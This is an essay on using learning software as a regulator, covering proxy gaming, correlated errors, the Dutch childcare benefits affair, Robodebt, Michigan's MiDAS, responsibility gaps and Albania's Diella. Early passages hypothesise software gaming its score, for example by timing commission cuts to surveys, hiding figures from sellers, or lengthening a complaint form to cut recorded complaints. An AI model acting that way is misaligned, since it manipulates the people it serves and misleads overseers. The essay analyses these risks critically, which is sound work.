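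Learning software doesn't always keep prices high, but it can do so without any agreement between sellers, and competition law mainly prohibits agreements. Each program also does just what its owner wants, so testing it alone would reveal no fault. The marketplace's own software might not detect the problem either. If it flags listings priced well above average, it would flag none when all the sellers' programs have settled on the same high price, because that price would be the average.

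### Changing what people approve of

People's approval depends partly on what they are used to and what they know, and a regulator can affect both. Training a regulator to win approval, as Koster and colleagues did with votes, may therefore still rely on a proxy, as training it on recorded complaints would.

Suppose the marketplace surveys its sellers every three months and trains its software to raise their average rating. With a steady commission of 10 percent, sellers rate the marketplace 6 out of 10. If the software charges 14 percent for two months and 11 percent in the month of the survey, sellers relieved by the drop might give it 7, even though they would be paying an average of 13 percent. Software that also chose which figures sellers could see might raise the rating without changing the commission.

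Koster and colleagues' planner had little opportunity to gain by changing people's tastes. It learned from virtual players whose way of voting stayed fixed during training, and it had no memory of earlier rounds. A regulator trained for years on the reactions of real people would have neither limitation.

Micah Carroll and colleagues studied a similar danger in 2022 in recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online. A system trained for long-term engagement can increase it by shifting users' preferences towards things that are easier to supply. In simulations, the researchers reduced this manipulation by keeping the preference changes the system caused close to ones they had judged acceptable in advance. That judgment is harder for a regulator to make, because people may have good reasons to change their minds about a rule after living under it.

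Elected governments also try to influence approval, for instance by cutting taxes shortly before an election. Voters know this, and opposition parties and newspapers point it out. But sellers might never suspect that their commission changes with the timing of surveys, particularly if each sees only her own bill.

### Human regulators, retraining and pilots

Defenders of machine regulators can answer that human regulation has the same weaknesses. Goodhart's law was originally about central bankers, and a human manager with a production bonus could also fill a warehouse with unsold bottles. In *Learning from Learning Machines*, LaCroix and Bengio (2020) argue that corporations and learning software both tend to end up at the edge of what the rules allow, because both pursue a measurable goal under explicit rules. Their test is whether a company could raise its profit if a law disappeared.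 If it could, it is already operating at that law's limit, and they regard corporate lobbying as strong evidence that many companies are.

This is a good answer to anyone who would reject machine regulators only because they rely on proxies, but it doesn't show that the risk is the same for software as for people. A clerk whose manager tells her to reduce complaints knows he doesn't want her to deter people with a longer complaint form. She may refuse to introduce one or tell a journalist, though she might do it anyway for a large enough bonus. Software has only the score to go by, and it can test thousands of forms in the time she takes to draft one.

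LaCroix and Bengio would rely less on exact rules and more on broad principles that people interpret. That may help with corporations, since a judge can punish a company for unfair dealing that no specific rule prohibits. It helps less with software, because engineers would have to turn the principle into a score. They could train the software on people's judgments of what is fair, but those judgments would be a proxy too.

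The company could also check results with a measure outside the score, such as phoning buyers to ask whether their order went well. This is probably the best protection against bad proxies, provided nobody later adds the answers to the objective function. But it can be expensive, because detecting a small change takes many calls. In the complaints example, bad orders rose from 3 percent to 3.5 percent. A sample of 500 buyers would on average include 15 bad orders before the change and 17 or 18 after it, a difference that could easily be chance.

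Another reply is that engineers can retrain a learned rule when people adapt to it. Suppose fraudsters' accounts originally showed up to 20 sales, and they respond to any threshold by adding fake sales equal to half of it. Each retraining then sets the threshold at 20 plus half the previous one, so it rises from 20 to 30, 35 and 37.5, and approaches 40. If fraudsters instead add as many fake sales as the whole threshold, it rises to 40, 60 and 80 and never settles. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining settles if people's reactions are weak enough.

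But a settled rule isn't necessarily a good one. At a threshold of 40, honest newcomers need twice as many sales as before to get their money promptly, and the company catches no more fraud than it did at the start. Retraining also doesn't fix a bad proxy. If the software learns again from recorded complaints, it will keep the longer form, because that form reduced them.

Pilot trials can catch mistakes that appear quickly and within a small group, such as a commission so high that sellers leave in the first week. They are much less likely to reveal price coordination that takes a year to develop or involves sellers outside the trial. A short trial also gives people little reason to look for loopholes. A fraudster might not spend 80 dollars on fake sales to beat a rule that could be gone next month, but he may once the company makes it permanent.

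## Can its mistakes be found and put right?

Some mistakes will get past any trial, so much depends on whether people can correct them afterwards. Somebody has to notice the mistake, trace its cause, stop it, and compensate the people it harmed.

A machine regulator can fail at each of these steps. Suppose the marketplace's software wrongly suspends Lena's account. The company may not notice, because its records look the same whether a suspended seller was honest or not. If she complains, an employee may see only a risk score of 0.91 and be unable to tell her what produced it. Even if he finds the cause, the company may keep using the software because the alternative is to hire clerks. If the company restores her account after six weeks, it can release her payments but can't bring back customers who have gone elsewhere.

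Defenders reply that software is easier to correct than a staff of clerks. It can log every decision, engineers can rerun a decision to see what caused it, and one change to the program corrects an error everywhere. With clerks, a supervisor has to find each person's mistakes separately. Large public programmes in the Netherlands, Australia and Michigan have tested this claim. In all three, the accused struggled to convince anyone they were innocent. Simple arithmetic also shows that even a very accurate program can accuse many innocent people.

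### Ten million payments a day

Suppose a company handles 10 million payments a day, of which 0.1 percent are fraudulent. Its software catches 99 percent of the frauds and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the honest payments.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Honest | 99,900 | 9,890,100 | 9,990,000 |

The software judges 99 percent of all payments correctly, and the company could truthfully advertise that. But about 91 percent of the payments it blocks are honest. Honest payments outnumber frauds by 999 to 1, so the software blocks more honest payments than frauds, even though it blocks nearly all the frauds and only a small percentage of the honest payments.

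The company would have to cut the share of honest payments it blocks from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent for even half of the blocked payments to be fraudulent.

Tax offices look for errors that are much more common than this, and they still check many people who have done nothing wrong. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2019), in *Data-driven selection of tax returns by the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration*, found that a fairly simple model for checking VAT refunds raised the share of returns with detected errors from 17 to 34 percent and brought in about 60 million euros a year. The auditors reasonably called this good progress, though about two thirds of the checks still found no error.

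A needless check does little harm if an inspector reads the return and approves it, but more if the taxpayer gets no money until she proves she did nothing wrong. If the payment company demanded such proof for every blocked payment, about ten in eleven demands would go to honest customers.

### Repeated errors and missing outcomes

The 99,900 wrongly blocked payments could come from 99,900 different people, or from a much smaller group whose payments the software blocks repeatedly. Repeated blocks are likely, because software with a fixed policy makes its mistakes consistently. In O'Reilly's *Automating ethics*, a columnist describes how a card company kept rejecting his card at a restaurant he often visited. The company could neither fix the transactions nor prevent further rejections.

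His other cards worked, so he could still pay for dinner. A citizen dealing with a tax office has no such alternative. Alternatives also help less when they all use the same model. Suppose five banks each wrongly reject 1 percent of honest applicants. If their errors are independent, all five reject only one honest applicant in 10 billion. If they rent the same model and give it the same data, they reject the same people, so one honest applicant in 100 is rejected by all five. Statisticians call such errors correlated. Each bank's own error rate is 1 percent either way, so none of them would see the problem in its own figures. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that employers who share a hiring algorithm can end up with worse staff overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the method each used before.

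Wrongful blocks are also hard to learn from. The company discovers its mistake when it pays a fraudster, because the buyer complains, but if it cancels an honest order, nobody finds out that the camera would have arrived. If engineers then retrain the software on these records and count cancelled orders as frauds, they reinforce its mistakes.

The payment company could fill this gap by letting through a random 1 percent of the payments it would otherwise block. That would be about 1,100 payments a day, roughly 1,000 of them legitimate and 100 fraudulent. If the average fraud costs 200 dollars, the test would cost about 20,000 dollars a day. Managers may be reluctant to spend that much on letting suspected fraud through, but without the test the company has little way of knowing that nine tenths of its blocks are wrong.

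### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Netherlands pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and checks their entitlement later, so a parent who received too much has to pay some of it back. From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax administration's benefits office used learning software called the risk classification model to choose which applications its staff should check by hand.

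The Dutch finance ministry explained the model to parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Staff trained it on thousands of applications that they had already judged correct or incorrect. Each month it gave every pending application a score between 0 and 1, based on facts such as income, number of children, and the distance between home and childcare. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 percent of applications scored below 0.2. Employees checked the highest-scoring applications without knowing the scores or the reasons for them.

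One of the facts was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) concluded in July 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

A check could delay a new applicant's first payment by up to several months. The ministry says that parents already receiving the benefit kept getting their old amount, and that the check delayed only any increase they had requested. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), however, the office suspended the benefits of parents the model selected. The office often asked parents for more evidence but, according to Amnesty, consistently refused to explain what was wrong or missing. The ministry concedes that the office wrongly adjusted benefits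 when documents didn't arrive or weren't recorded properly.

The law then turned small errors into large debts. For example, childcare might cost 10,000 euros a year, of which the state pays 9,000 and the parent 1,000. Under what investigators call the all-or-nothing approach, a parent who paid only 900 of her share could have to return all 9,000. Amnesty International reports that a missing signature could have similarly severe consequences. The office demanded immediate repayment in a lump sum, according to Amnesty, and some families lost their homes.

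The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. By the end of 2025 the state had assessed more than 69,000 claims for compensation (Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament) and had paid more than 1.7 billion euros, an average of about 40,400 euros for each parent it recognised as a victim (Eerste Kamer, the upper house, 2026). Redress still isn't finished. The government told the lower house, the Tweede Kamer, that another 286 parents had asked for additional damages between 1 April and 1 June 2026.

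### Robodebt

Australia used its Robodebt scheme from July 2015 to November 2019 to look for people it had overpaid in welfare. The main method was income averaging, a fixed rule that needs no machine learning. The welfare agency spread a person's yearly income, as recorded by the tax office, evenly over the year and compared the result with the fortnightly income the person had reported.

A student might work full time for half the year, earning 1,000 dollars a fortnight, and receive a benefit for the other half, when she earns nothing. Averaging makes it look as if she earned 500 dollars every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above 150 dollars a fortnight, the agency appears to have overpaid her by 175 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights she received it. She gets a bill for 2,275 dollars, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

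The rule works only for people who earn about the same all year. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who wrote a report for the official inquiry, points out that students and people without standard full-time jobs are unlikely to have such steady earnings. They are also more likely to need a benefit for part of the year.

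The agency asked people to explain the mismatch, often with payslips. Some of the debts it pursued went back to the financial year 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking and insurance regulator. A person who couldn't produce a payslip from a café that had since closed could end up owing the averaged debt.

Robodebt raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government recovered more than 750 million of that from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). It settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt based even partly on averaging. In 2025 it agreed to pay another 475 million in compensation. The official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, examined who had designed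 the scheme and how the government handled complaints. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The system compared what claimants and employers had reported and applied written rules to any mismatch. Like Robodebt, it sometimes averaged income across a quarter. A worker who earned 6,500 dollars in six weeks and then lost her job could appear to have earned 500 dollars in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the weeks when she claimed benefits.

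MiDAS went further than Robodebt by also making fraud findings. It sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using, and those who didn't answer within ten days could be found to have committed fraud. They then had to repay the benefit, plus a penalty of up to four times its amount. Someone falsely found to have obtained $2,000 by fraud could therefore owe $10,000, which the state could take from their wages and tax refunds.

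The agency later reviewed these findings. Of the 40,195 that MiDAS had made without human involvement by August 2015, 85 percent were wrong. Of another 22,589 in which staff had taken some part, 44 percent were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were false. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to sue the state for damages for violating their right to fair procedure under the state's constitution. Later that year, the state agreed to pay 20 million dollars.

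### How much of the harm came from learning?

Robodebt and MiDAS applied rules that people had written, so a ban on learning software would not have prevented either. Learning played a part only in the Dutch affair, and researchers disagree about how large a part. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) describes an anti-fraud policy, based on a risk-detection algorithm, that wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate fraudsters.

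The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives reasons to think the model accounted for a smaller part of this. A separate team investigated organised fraud, often through childcare providers. The tax administration told the authority that the model did not choose that team's cases, although the team sometimes looked up people's scores. An employee said that the model passed the 100 highest-scoring applications to staff in a month. At that rate it would have selected about 8,000 applications in all. The true number may be higher, because the benefits office said that staff checked practically every application scoring above 0.8.

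*Blind voor mens en recht* (Tweede Kamer, 2024), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, mainly blames people and institutions. It found that lawmakers wrote bad laws, officials treated mistakes as fraud, and administrative judges knew about the worst cases and ignored them. It also found that agencies had to justify their work by the money it recovered, so they went looking for fraud that wasn't there.

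Learning could still have made things worse, because staff's verdicts on the applications the model selected became training examples. If an employee misplaced a parent's contract and marked her application incorrect, the model could learn to select applications from similar parents. The office also added randomly chosen applications, which help to show how people outside the suspected groups behave but don't correct wrong verdicts.

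Many of the highest-scoring applicants were single parents or had low incomes. DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud* reports that 82.3 percent of the 1,000 highest-scoring households had an income below 20,000 euros. The Ministerie van Financiën says this is partly because poorer families receive the largest benefits, but that it can't rule out bias. It admits that staff evaluated the model's technical performance and revenue without thinking enough about its results as a whole.

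Learning did help in the case of nationality. As the model received more correct applications from people without Dutch nationality, this factor lost its influence, and the office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. A fixed rule would have kept the same weight until somebody changed it. But the deputy national ombudsman had questioned the use of nationality in 2013, and an official could have deleted it that year.

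Automation probably did more damage than learning did. Australian officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but they opened only about 20,000 such reviews a year. By late 2016, the automated scheme was opening about that many a week. In Michigan, fully automated findings were wrong almost twice as often as those in which staff took part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so automation may not explain the whole difference. Staff were also a poor safeguard, since 44 percent of the findings they took part in were wrong.

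### Can one change correct everything?

The defenders are partly right about logs, which can let investigators date a change in a model more precisely than they could ever date a change in a clerk's prejudices. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens obtained eight versions of the Dutch model's scoring table, dated from March 2016 to April 2019, and could see from them when nationality disappeared from it.

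But mistakes are hard to find if nobody keeps the logs. The benefits office hadn't documented the model's training before March 2016, so the authority couldn't check for itself whether the model had used nationality before then. An employee had also deleted the results of separate searches for applicants by nationality, citing privacy rules. In July 2017 the tax administration told the authority that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks, and it didn't withdraw that statement until April 2019.

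Robodebt best supports the claim that every case can be corrected at once. The agency knew which debts it had calculated by averaging, so the government could cancel all of them with a single decision. The Dutch state had to assess more than 69,000 claims individually, because many laws, officials and lost documents had caused the harm. A learned policy that changes every few months could also be hard to correct, unless the regulator records which version produced each decision. The regulator would also need to rerun old cases on the corrected version to find out whose outcomes would have differed.

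| | Dutch risk model | Robodebt | MiDAS fraud findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision method | Learned score, then a human check | Fixed averaging rule | Fixed rules, often with no human check |
| Period | April 2013 to November 2019 | July 2015 to November 2019 | October 2013 to August 2015 |
| Who had to prove the error | The parent | The welfare recipient | The claimant |

None of these programmes stopped quickly, even though an official could have switched off the software in a day. Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 and continued for almost three more years. The Dutch national ombudsman called the benefits office disproportionately harsh in 2017, two years before the office stopped using the model. Even then, according to the ministry, the office stopped because it needed the staff to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints. It shut the model down permanently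 in July 2020 because the model did not comply with privacy law.

Putting the burden of proof on the accused also made the errors harder to notice. A person who couldn't find an old payslip might pay, and the agency would record the debt as correctly collected, so false debts could make the scheme look successful. Successful appeals didn't stop the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases while Robodebt was running. Each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the agency kept using the method on everyone else.

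### Pilots, limits and appeals

These cases suggest that a regulator needs safeguards that work even when its managers would prefer not to know about a problem. Robodebt had the most obvious safeguard, a pilot, which began in early 2015, according to Services Australia, the agency that ran it. But if a pilot measures only the money recovered, false debts will look like success. Someone also has to compare the decisions with the facts, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model. When the error rate is very high, a small sample is enough to reveal it. If Michigan had carefully checked 50 of MiDAS's fraud findings, it could have expected about 42 to be wrong.

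The payment company could also use a circuit breaker, as stock exchanges do, and suspend automatic blocking whenever the software blocks more than 2 percent of payments in an hour. That would catch a sudden failure, but the software in the example wrongly blocks about 1 percent every day and would never reach the limit. The company would do better to base the limit on the share of blocks that prove wrong, which it can estimate by releasing some blocked payments at random. It also has to decide how to handle payments while the software is off, because making them all wait for a clerk could leave millions of people without money.

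Automatic expiry ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. The Dutch model ran for more than six years, and a yearly deadline would have required officials to justify it several times. But renewal can become a formality, so the deadline works best if an outside auditor must first publish the error rate. Single decisions can expire too. If the marketplace's hold on a payment ended after five days unless an employee confirmed it with a reason, the company would have to prove its case instead of Lena having to prove hers. Fraudsters might wait out the five days when staff were busy.

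A reversible hold leaves time to correct a mistake before a decision becomes final. O'Reilly's essay recommends email spam filters as a model, since they keep a suspicious message in a folder for 30 days so that its owner can recover it. The marketplace's payment holds can work the same way if Lena knows about the hold and can manage without the money for a few days.

An appeal lets a person challenge a decision and have it changed, which lawyers call contestability. Many people need an adviser to appeal, and someone who has just lost her income can't pay for one, so the regulator or the state should pay. Appeals can also become very expensive for the company. If 2 percent of the 99,900 wrongly blocked customers appealed each day and each case took 20 minutes, the company would need about 83 full-time reviewers. If all of them appealed, it would need more than 4,000. Charging the company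 for successful appeals would give it a reason to make fewer mistakes.

Robodebt shows that funding appeals would not be enough. A successful appeal should also make the regulator look for everyone else harmed by the same rule, and suspend the rule if there are many. Software makes that search much easier than it would be with clerks, provided the records exist. The reviewer also needs evidence or a method that the original software didn't use, because running the same model again would repeat its errors.

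### When harm can't be reversed

According to O'Reilly, the researcher Anna Lauren Hoffmann thinks giving people a means of redress is more important than making every decision correctly. That is reasonable for a delayed camera payment, but redress can't undo every harm. The Robodebt inquiry heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts.

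NL Times' *Dutch child benefits scandal led to thousands of forced family separations* describes a report that the authorities took at least 3,532 children from their families because of financial turmoil caused by the benefits affair. It is hard to establish how many of these removals the affair caused, since some might have happened anyway. In 2022, Statistics Netherlands found no sign that affected families faced child protection measures more often than similar families. But where the affair did lead to a removal, 30,000 euros paid years later can't give the family back the time they lost.

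Appeals and yearly expiry mostly act too late to prevent such harm. Pilots and circuit breakers reduce the number of people harmed, but they don't protect the first people affected. A hold on a payment isn't really reversible for someone who needs the money for rent, because releasing it later doesn't undo an eviction. Delaying the damaging step until the regulator has proved its case helps most. A welfare office, for example, would keep paying during an investigation and collect a disputed debt only after an independent decision.

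The state would lose some money to fraud this way. Suppose that wrongly stopping a benefit does 20,000 dollars' worth of harm to an honest family, while continuing a fraudulent one during the investigation costs the state 1,000 dollars. If p is the probability of fraud, stopping the benefit is worthwhile only if 1,000p exceeds 20,000(1 − p), so p must be above about 0.95. A flag that is right 9 percent of the time, like the blocks in the payment example, is far below that threshold.

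Continued payments can also build up a debt that an honest but mistaken family can't repay. The Dutch office introduced its model partly to prevent this, by catching errors before the overpayments grew. An office that keeps paying during an investigation therefore needs to limit how it recovers the money, for example by accepting small instalments and reclaiming only the amount overpaid.

Once a pensioner's savings reach a thief's account abroad, her bank may never recover them, whereas holding an honest transfer for a day usually does little damage. A bank can therefore reasonably hold a large, unusual transfer on much weaker evidence than a welfare office needs to stop a family's income, provided it tells the customer immediately and a person can release the money the same day.

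## Who answers for its decisions, and does a human supervisor settle the matter?

If the marketplace wrongly suspends Lena's account for six weeks, she may want an explanation, an admission from whoever was at fault, and money for her lost sales. People call all of these accountability, but the marketplace can provide one without the others. It could pay her $2,000 and explain nothing, or show her exactly how the software scored her account and deny that anyone was at fault.

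*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes blame for wrongdoing from the duty to explain oneself, which officials owe to the public and people owe to one another, and from the duty to prevent harm. Engineers and managers may neglect this last duty if they look only at a system's technical benefits. The paper treats compensation as one purpose of blame, but compensation doesn't require blame, since insurers pay for accidents that were nobody's fault.

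### The responsibility gap

Most of the philosophical debate is about blame. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions for being held responsible. Matthias (2004) introduced the term in *The responsibility gap*, beginning with how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The manufacturer provides a manual describing what the machine will do. An operator who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the results, but if the machine behaves differently from the description, the manufacturer is responsible.

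Learning software upsets this division because its behaviour can change after the manufacturer releases it. Matthias imagines a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which causes a large financial loss. Nobody in the building told the lift to do this, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings while in use. The lift may also have been well engineered, since software that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias therefore regards these errors as a necessary part of learning, not a flaw in the product.

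The argument is that a person is responsible for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently. On this view, nobody has enough knowledge or control with learning software, so some of the harm it does is nobody's responsibility. Matthias thought that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with this gap in responsibility.

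In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death. He thought that neither the programmer nor the commanding officer could fairly be blamed when the weapon itself had selected the target, and that punishing a machine is pointless because it can't suffer. A welfare office could adopt a similar principle and refuse to take away a family's income by any method that leaves nobody to answer for mistakes. That would rule out learning software only if nobody can answer for the software's mistakes.

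### How much does someone have to know?

The owner of the marketplace can't predict that his software will suspend Lena on 3 May, but he can find out that it wrongly suspends about one honest seller in a hundred. People can be at fault without knowing who their victim will be, as drunk drivers are. Matthias himself allows, in a footnote, that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. This applies to many of the harms a machine regulator does, because its owner keeps using it for years and can measure its errors. The officials who ran Robodebt and the Dutch benefits office continued for years after others had warned them.

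The argument is stronger for new kinds of harm. A shopkeeper who bought a pricing program in 2015 could honestly say he hadn't expected it to learn to punish a rival's discounts. That excuse is much weaker since 2020, when Calvano and colleagues published experiments in which pricing programs learned to do this.

Better records can also reduce ignorance. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes recording what automated agents did and who authorised them, so that investigators could work out what caused a harm. Lena could then learn why the software suspended her, but the record would do less to settle who was to blame, because finding the cause afterwards doesn't show that anyone could have known about it beforehand.

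### Control shared among many people

The owner doesn't make each decision, but he decides whether to use the software, how much power it gets and when to switch it off. Responsibility is harder to assign when several people share this control, as they usually do. Suppose a supplier trained the model on bad records, a manager set a low threshold for suspension, and a director dismissed half the clerks who handled complaints. Each can say that their own choice would have done little harm by itself.

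Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies had it long before learning software. They think AI adds to it by making the whole arrangement harder to understand and by involving more people, often at private contractors whose work the public can't easily examine.

When many people contribute to a system's decisions, regulators can assign responsibility in advance. Since 2016, British regulators have required banks to name a senior manager for each important part of the business. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. A regulator later fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, 81,620 pounds because he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure the main supplier was ready. The system was ordinary software,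 but the same duty could apply to the manager of a learning system, because she can take reasonable precautions without predicting each output.

Caputo, writing about government agencies, distinguishes between whether outsiders can understand a decision and whether they can identify the official or institution responsible for it. A named manager helps them identify who is responsible, even when the software remains hard to understand.

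### Making someone pay

The gap in responsibility is easiest to close for compensation, because the law can require someone to pay even if they did nothing wrong. Under strict liability, the keeper of an escaped tiger must pay for the damage it does, even if the cage was strong.

Suppose the marketplace's software wrongly suspends 200 sellers a year and each loses 600 dollars. Hiring more reviewers would cost 50,000 dollars a year and prevent half of these mistakes. If the sellers bear their own losses, the company saves 50,000 dollars by not hiring the reviewers. If it has to compensate every seller, without proof that anyone was careless, hiring them saves it 60,000 dollars in compensation, which is more than they cost.

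Companies can often be liable under older rules too. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereaved travellers. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument.

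European law would be less useful to Lena. A revised directive on product liability covers software and doesn't require victims to prove fault, but it applies only to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims can also claim only for injury, damaged property or lost data, and Lena lost income. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI.

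Holding an owner liable is also impossible if nobody can find them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests finding ways to hold software agents themselves accountable when they trade without any identifiable person behind them. To pay compensation, such an agent would need money that a court could seize. The marketplace could require every automated trader to pay a deposit before its first sale.

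Even reliable compensation is insufficient. A company may treat 120,000 dollars a year in payments as an ordinary business expense, and when a government pays, the money comes from taxpayers. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that new liability rules are enough even if people don't change how they understand and carry out their duties.

### Philosophers who deny or welcome the gap

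Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that technology has not created a responsibility gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices that people can extend to new technology. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes his approach as corrective and forward-looking. On this view, sellers could hold the marketplace to account partly by making it retrain the software and change its procedures. The Cambridge University Press chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also denies that autonomous AI causes a gap.

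Lena may still feel that correcting the program doesn't answer the wrong done to her. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, suggest that the debate repeats an older disagreement about how much reactions such as resentment matter to responsibility. People who think responsibility is mainly about preventing a repeat of the wrong will see few responsibility gaps, while those who think a serious wrong calls for someone who can be resented will see a gap wherever they can't find a culprit.

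A responsibility gap is most plausible in criminal law. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent could commit a crime for which nobody is responsible, because the agent has no legal personhood and its developer couldn't predict what it would do. If a pricing program learned by itself to keep prices high, a prosecutor might be unable to prove that any person intended it. Nobody could then be criminally punished, though a government could still make the owner repay customers.

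In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome when every option seriously wrongs someone. Suppose an emergency fund can help only 60 of 100 equally desperate families. A clerk who has to choose may feel guilty for years, and leaving the choice to software would spare her that guilt. This is a real benefit, though a lottery would provide it too. The minister who decided that the fund would cover only 60 families should still answer for that decision.

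People can usually find someone who should have measured a machine regulator's errors, and a legislature can decide who pays for them. The gap argument therefore doesn't rule out holding someone responsible, but it does show that these roles may stay empty unless somebody fills them before the software starts work.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, presented a virtual minister for public procurement called Diella. The software had started that year as an assistant on the government's website for public services. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said that Diella would manage and award all public tenders and free them completely from corruption. The government did not say who would supervise it.

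Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if the minister, Diella, made a mistake or helped someone commit fraud, and suggested the programmer. Rama, however, said in a statement quoted in El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* that the government was delegating only the fast processing of data, not final decisions. That would make Diella an adviser to officials rather than the sole decider on contracts. If an official signs every contract, the police can question that official.

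Albania's special anti-corruption prosecution office, SPAK, soon had suspects in an investigation of AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella, but the case was not about anything Diella had done. SPAK accuses AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, of rigging the agency's tenders as part of a criminal group. Both were under house arrest until Delibashi's release on 24 March 2026, which Radio Nacional's *E akuzuar si pjesë e grupit kriminal në AKSHI* reported. SPAK accuses two businessmen in the same case of intimidating bidders and unlawfully detaining someone.

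These are allegations. Albeu's *VIDEO/ Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* reported that in mid-November 2026 Karçanaj, by then the agency's former director, still had to report regularly to the prosecutors. They had seized assets worth 40 million euros from her and four others. The case doesn't show that Diella is corrupt, since it concerns tenders run by people. But if the accusations are true, the people in charge of a supposedly incorruptible minister were corrupt, and the police did know whom to arrest.

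An honest error would be harder to deal with. Suppose Diella misreads a certificate and excludes a builder from a road contract worth 5 million euros. Nobody has taken a bribe, so the police have no reason to arrest anyone, just as if a clerk had made the mistake. The builder needs to know why he lost, to have an official reconsider his bid, and to claim his losses from a public body. The opposition's question is a good one about fraud, but it doesn't cover these remedies.

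A minister also has to answer to parliament, which can question her and force her out, but its members gain nothing by forcing out a program. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) discusses the concern that AI systems may become "responsibility shields", absorbing blame that belongs to people. The Albanian president's decree of September 2025 dealt with this, at least politically, by making Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

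The system that was to do the minister's work took much longer. NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026) reported in March that Rama wanted to complete the reform in 2027. In May 2026, according to Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*, he said experts had written 450 pages of specifications and the government was ready to start building. In November he again said it was ready to start.

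The November speech also changed the promise. About a week earlier, Rama was aiming for procurement carried out entirely by AI, according to 24 Orë's *Rama*. In the summary of the speech by the government's Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology will support every stage of procurement while humans continue to make the decisions. Rama's own words are less clear. He said that Diella would supervise the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids, so the software would be supervising the officials.

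Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, to handle particular procurement processes. He promised that the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen" (as translated in Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*) and that losing bidders could check every page by hand. This might help the excluded builder more than an assurance that a human had signed the decision, because he could find the misread certificate himself. But if he lost because of a learned quality score, reading the pages might not tell him why.

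### What supervisors do in practice

Governments often respond to worries about responsibility by promising, as Rama did, that a person will make or check each decision. Matthias considered this answer in 2004 when discussing software that diagnoses lung cancer where no specialist is available. He wrote that if every machine had a human expert to control it, nobody would need the machine.

That doesn't follow, since one expert may be able to check several machines. But the argument does explain why checks become shallow. The payment company described earlier blocks 109,800 payments a day. Spending two minutes on each would take about 460 employees working eight-hour days, while spending ten seconds would take 38. A company that bought the software to save on staff will be tempted to allow only ten seconds.

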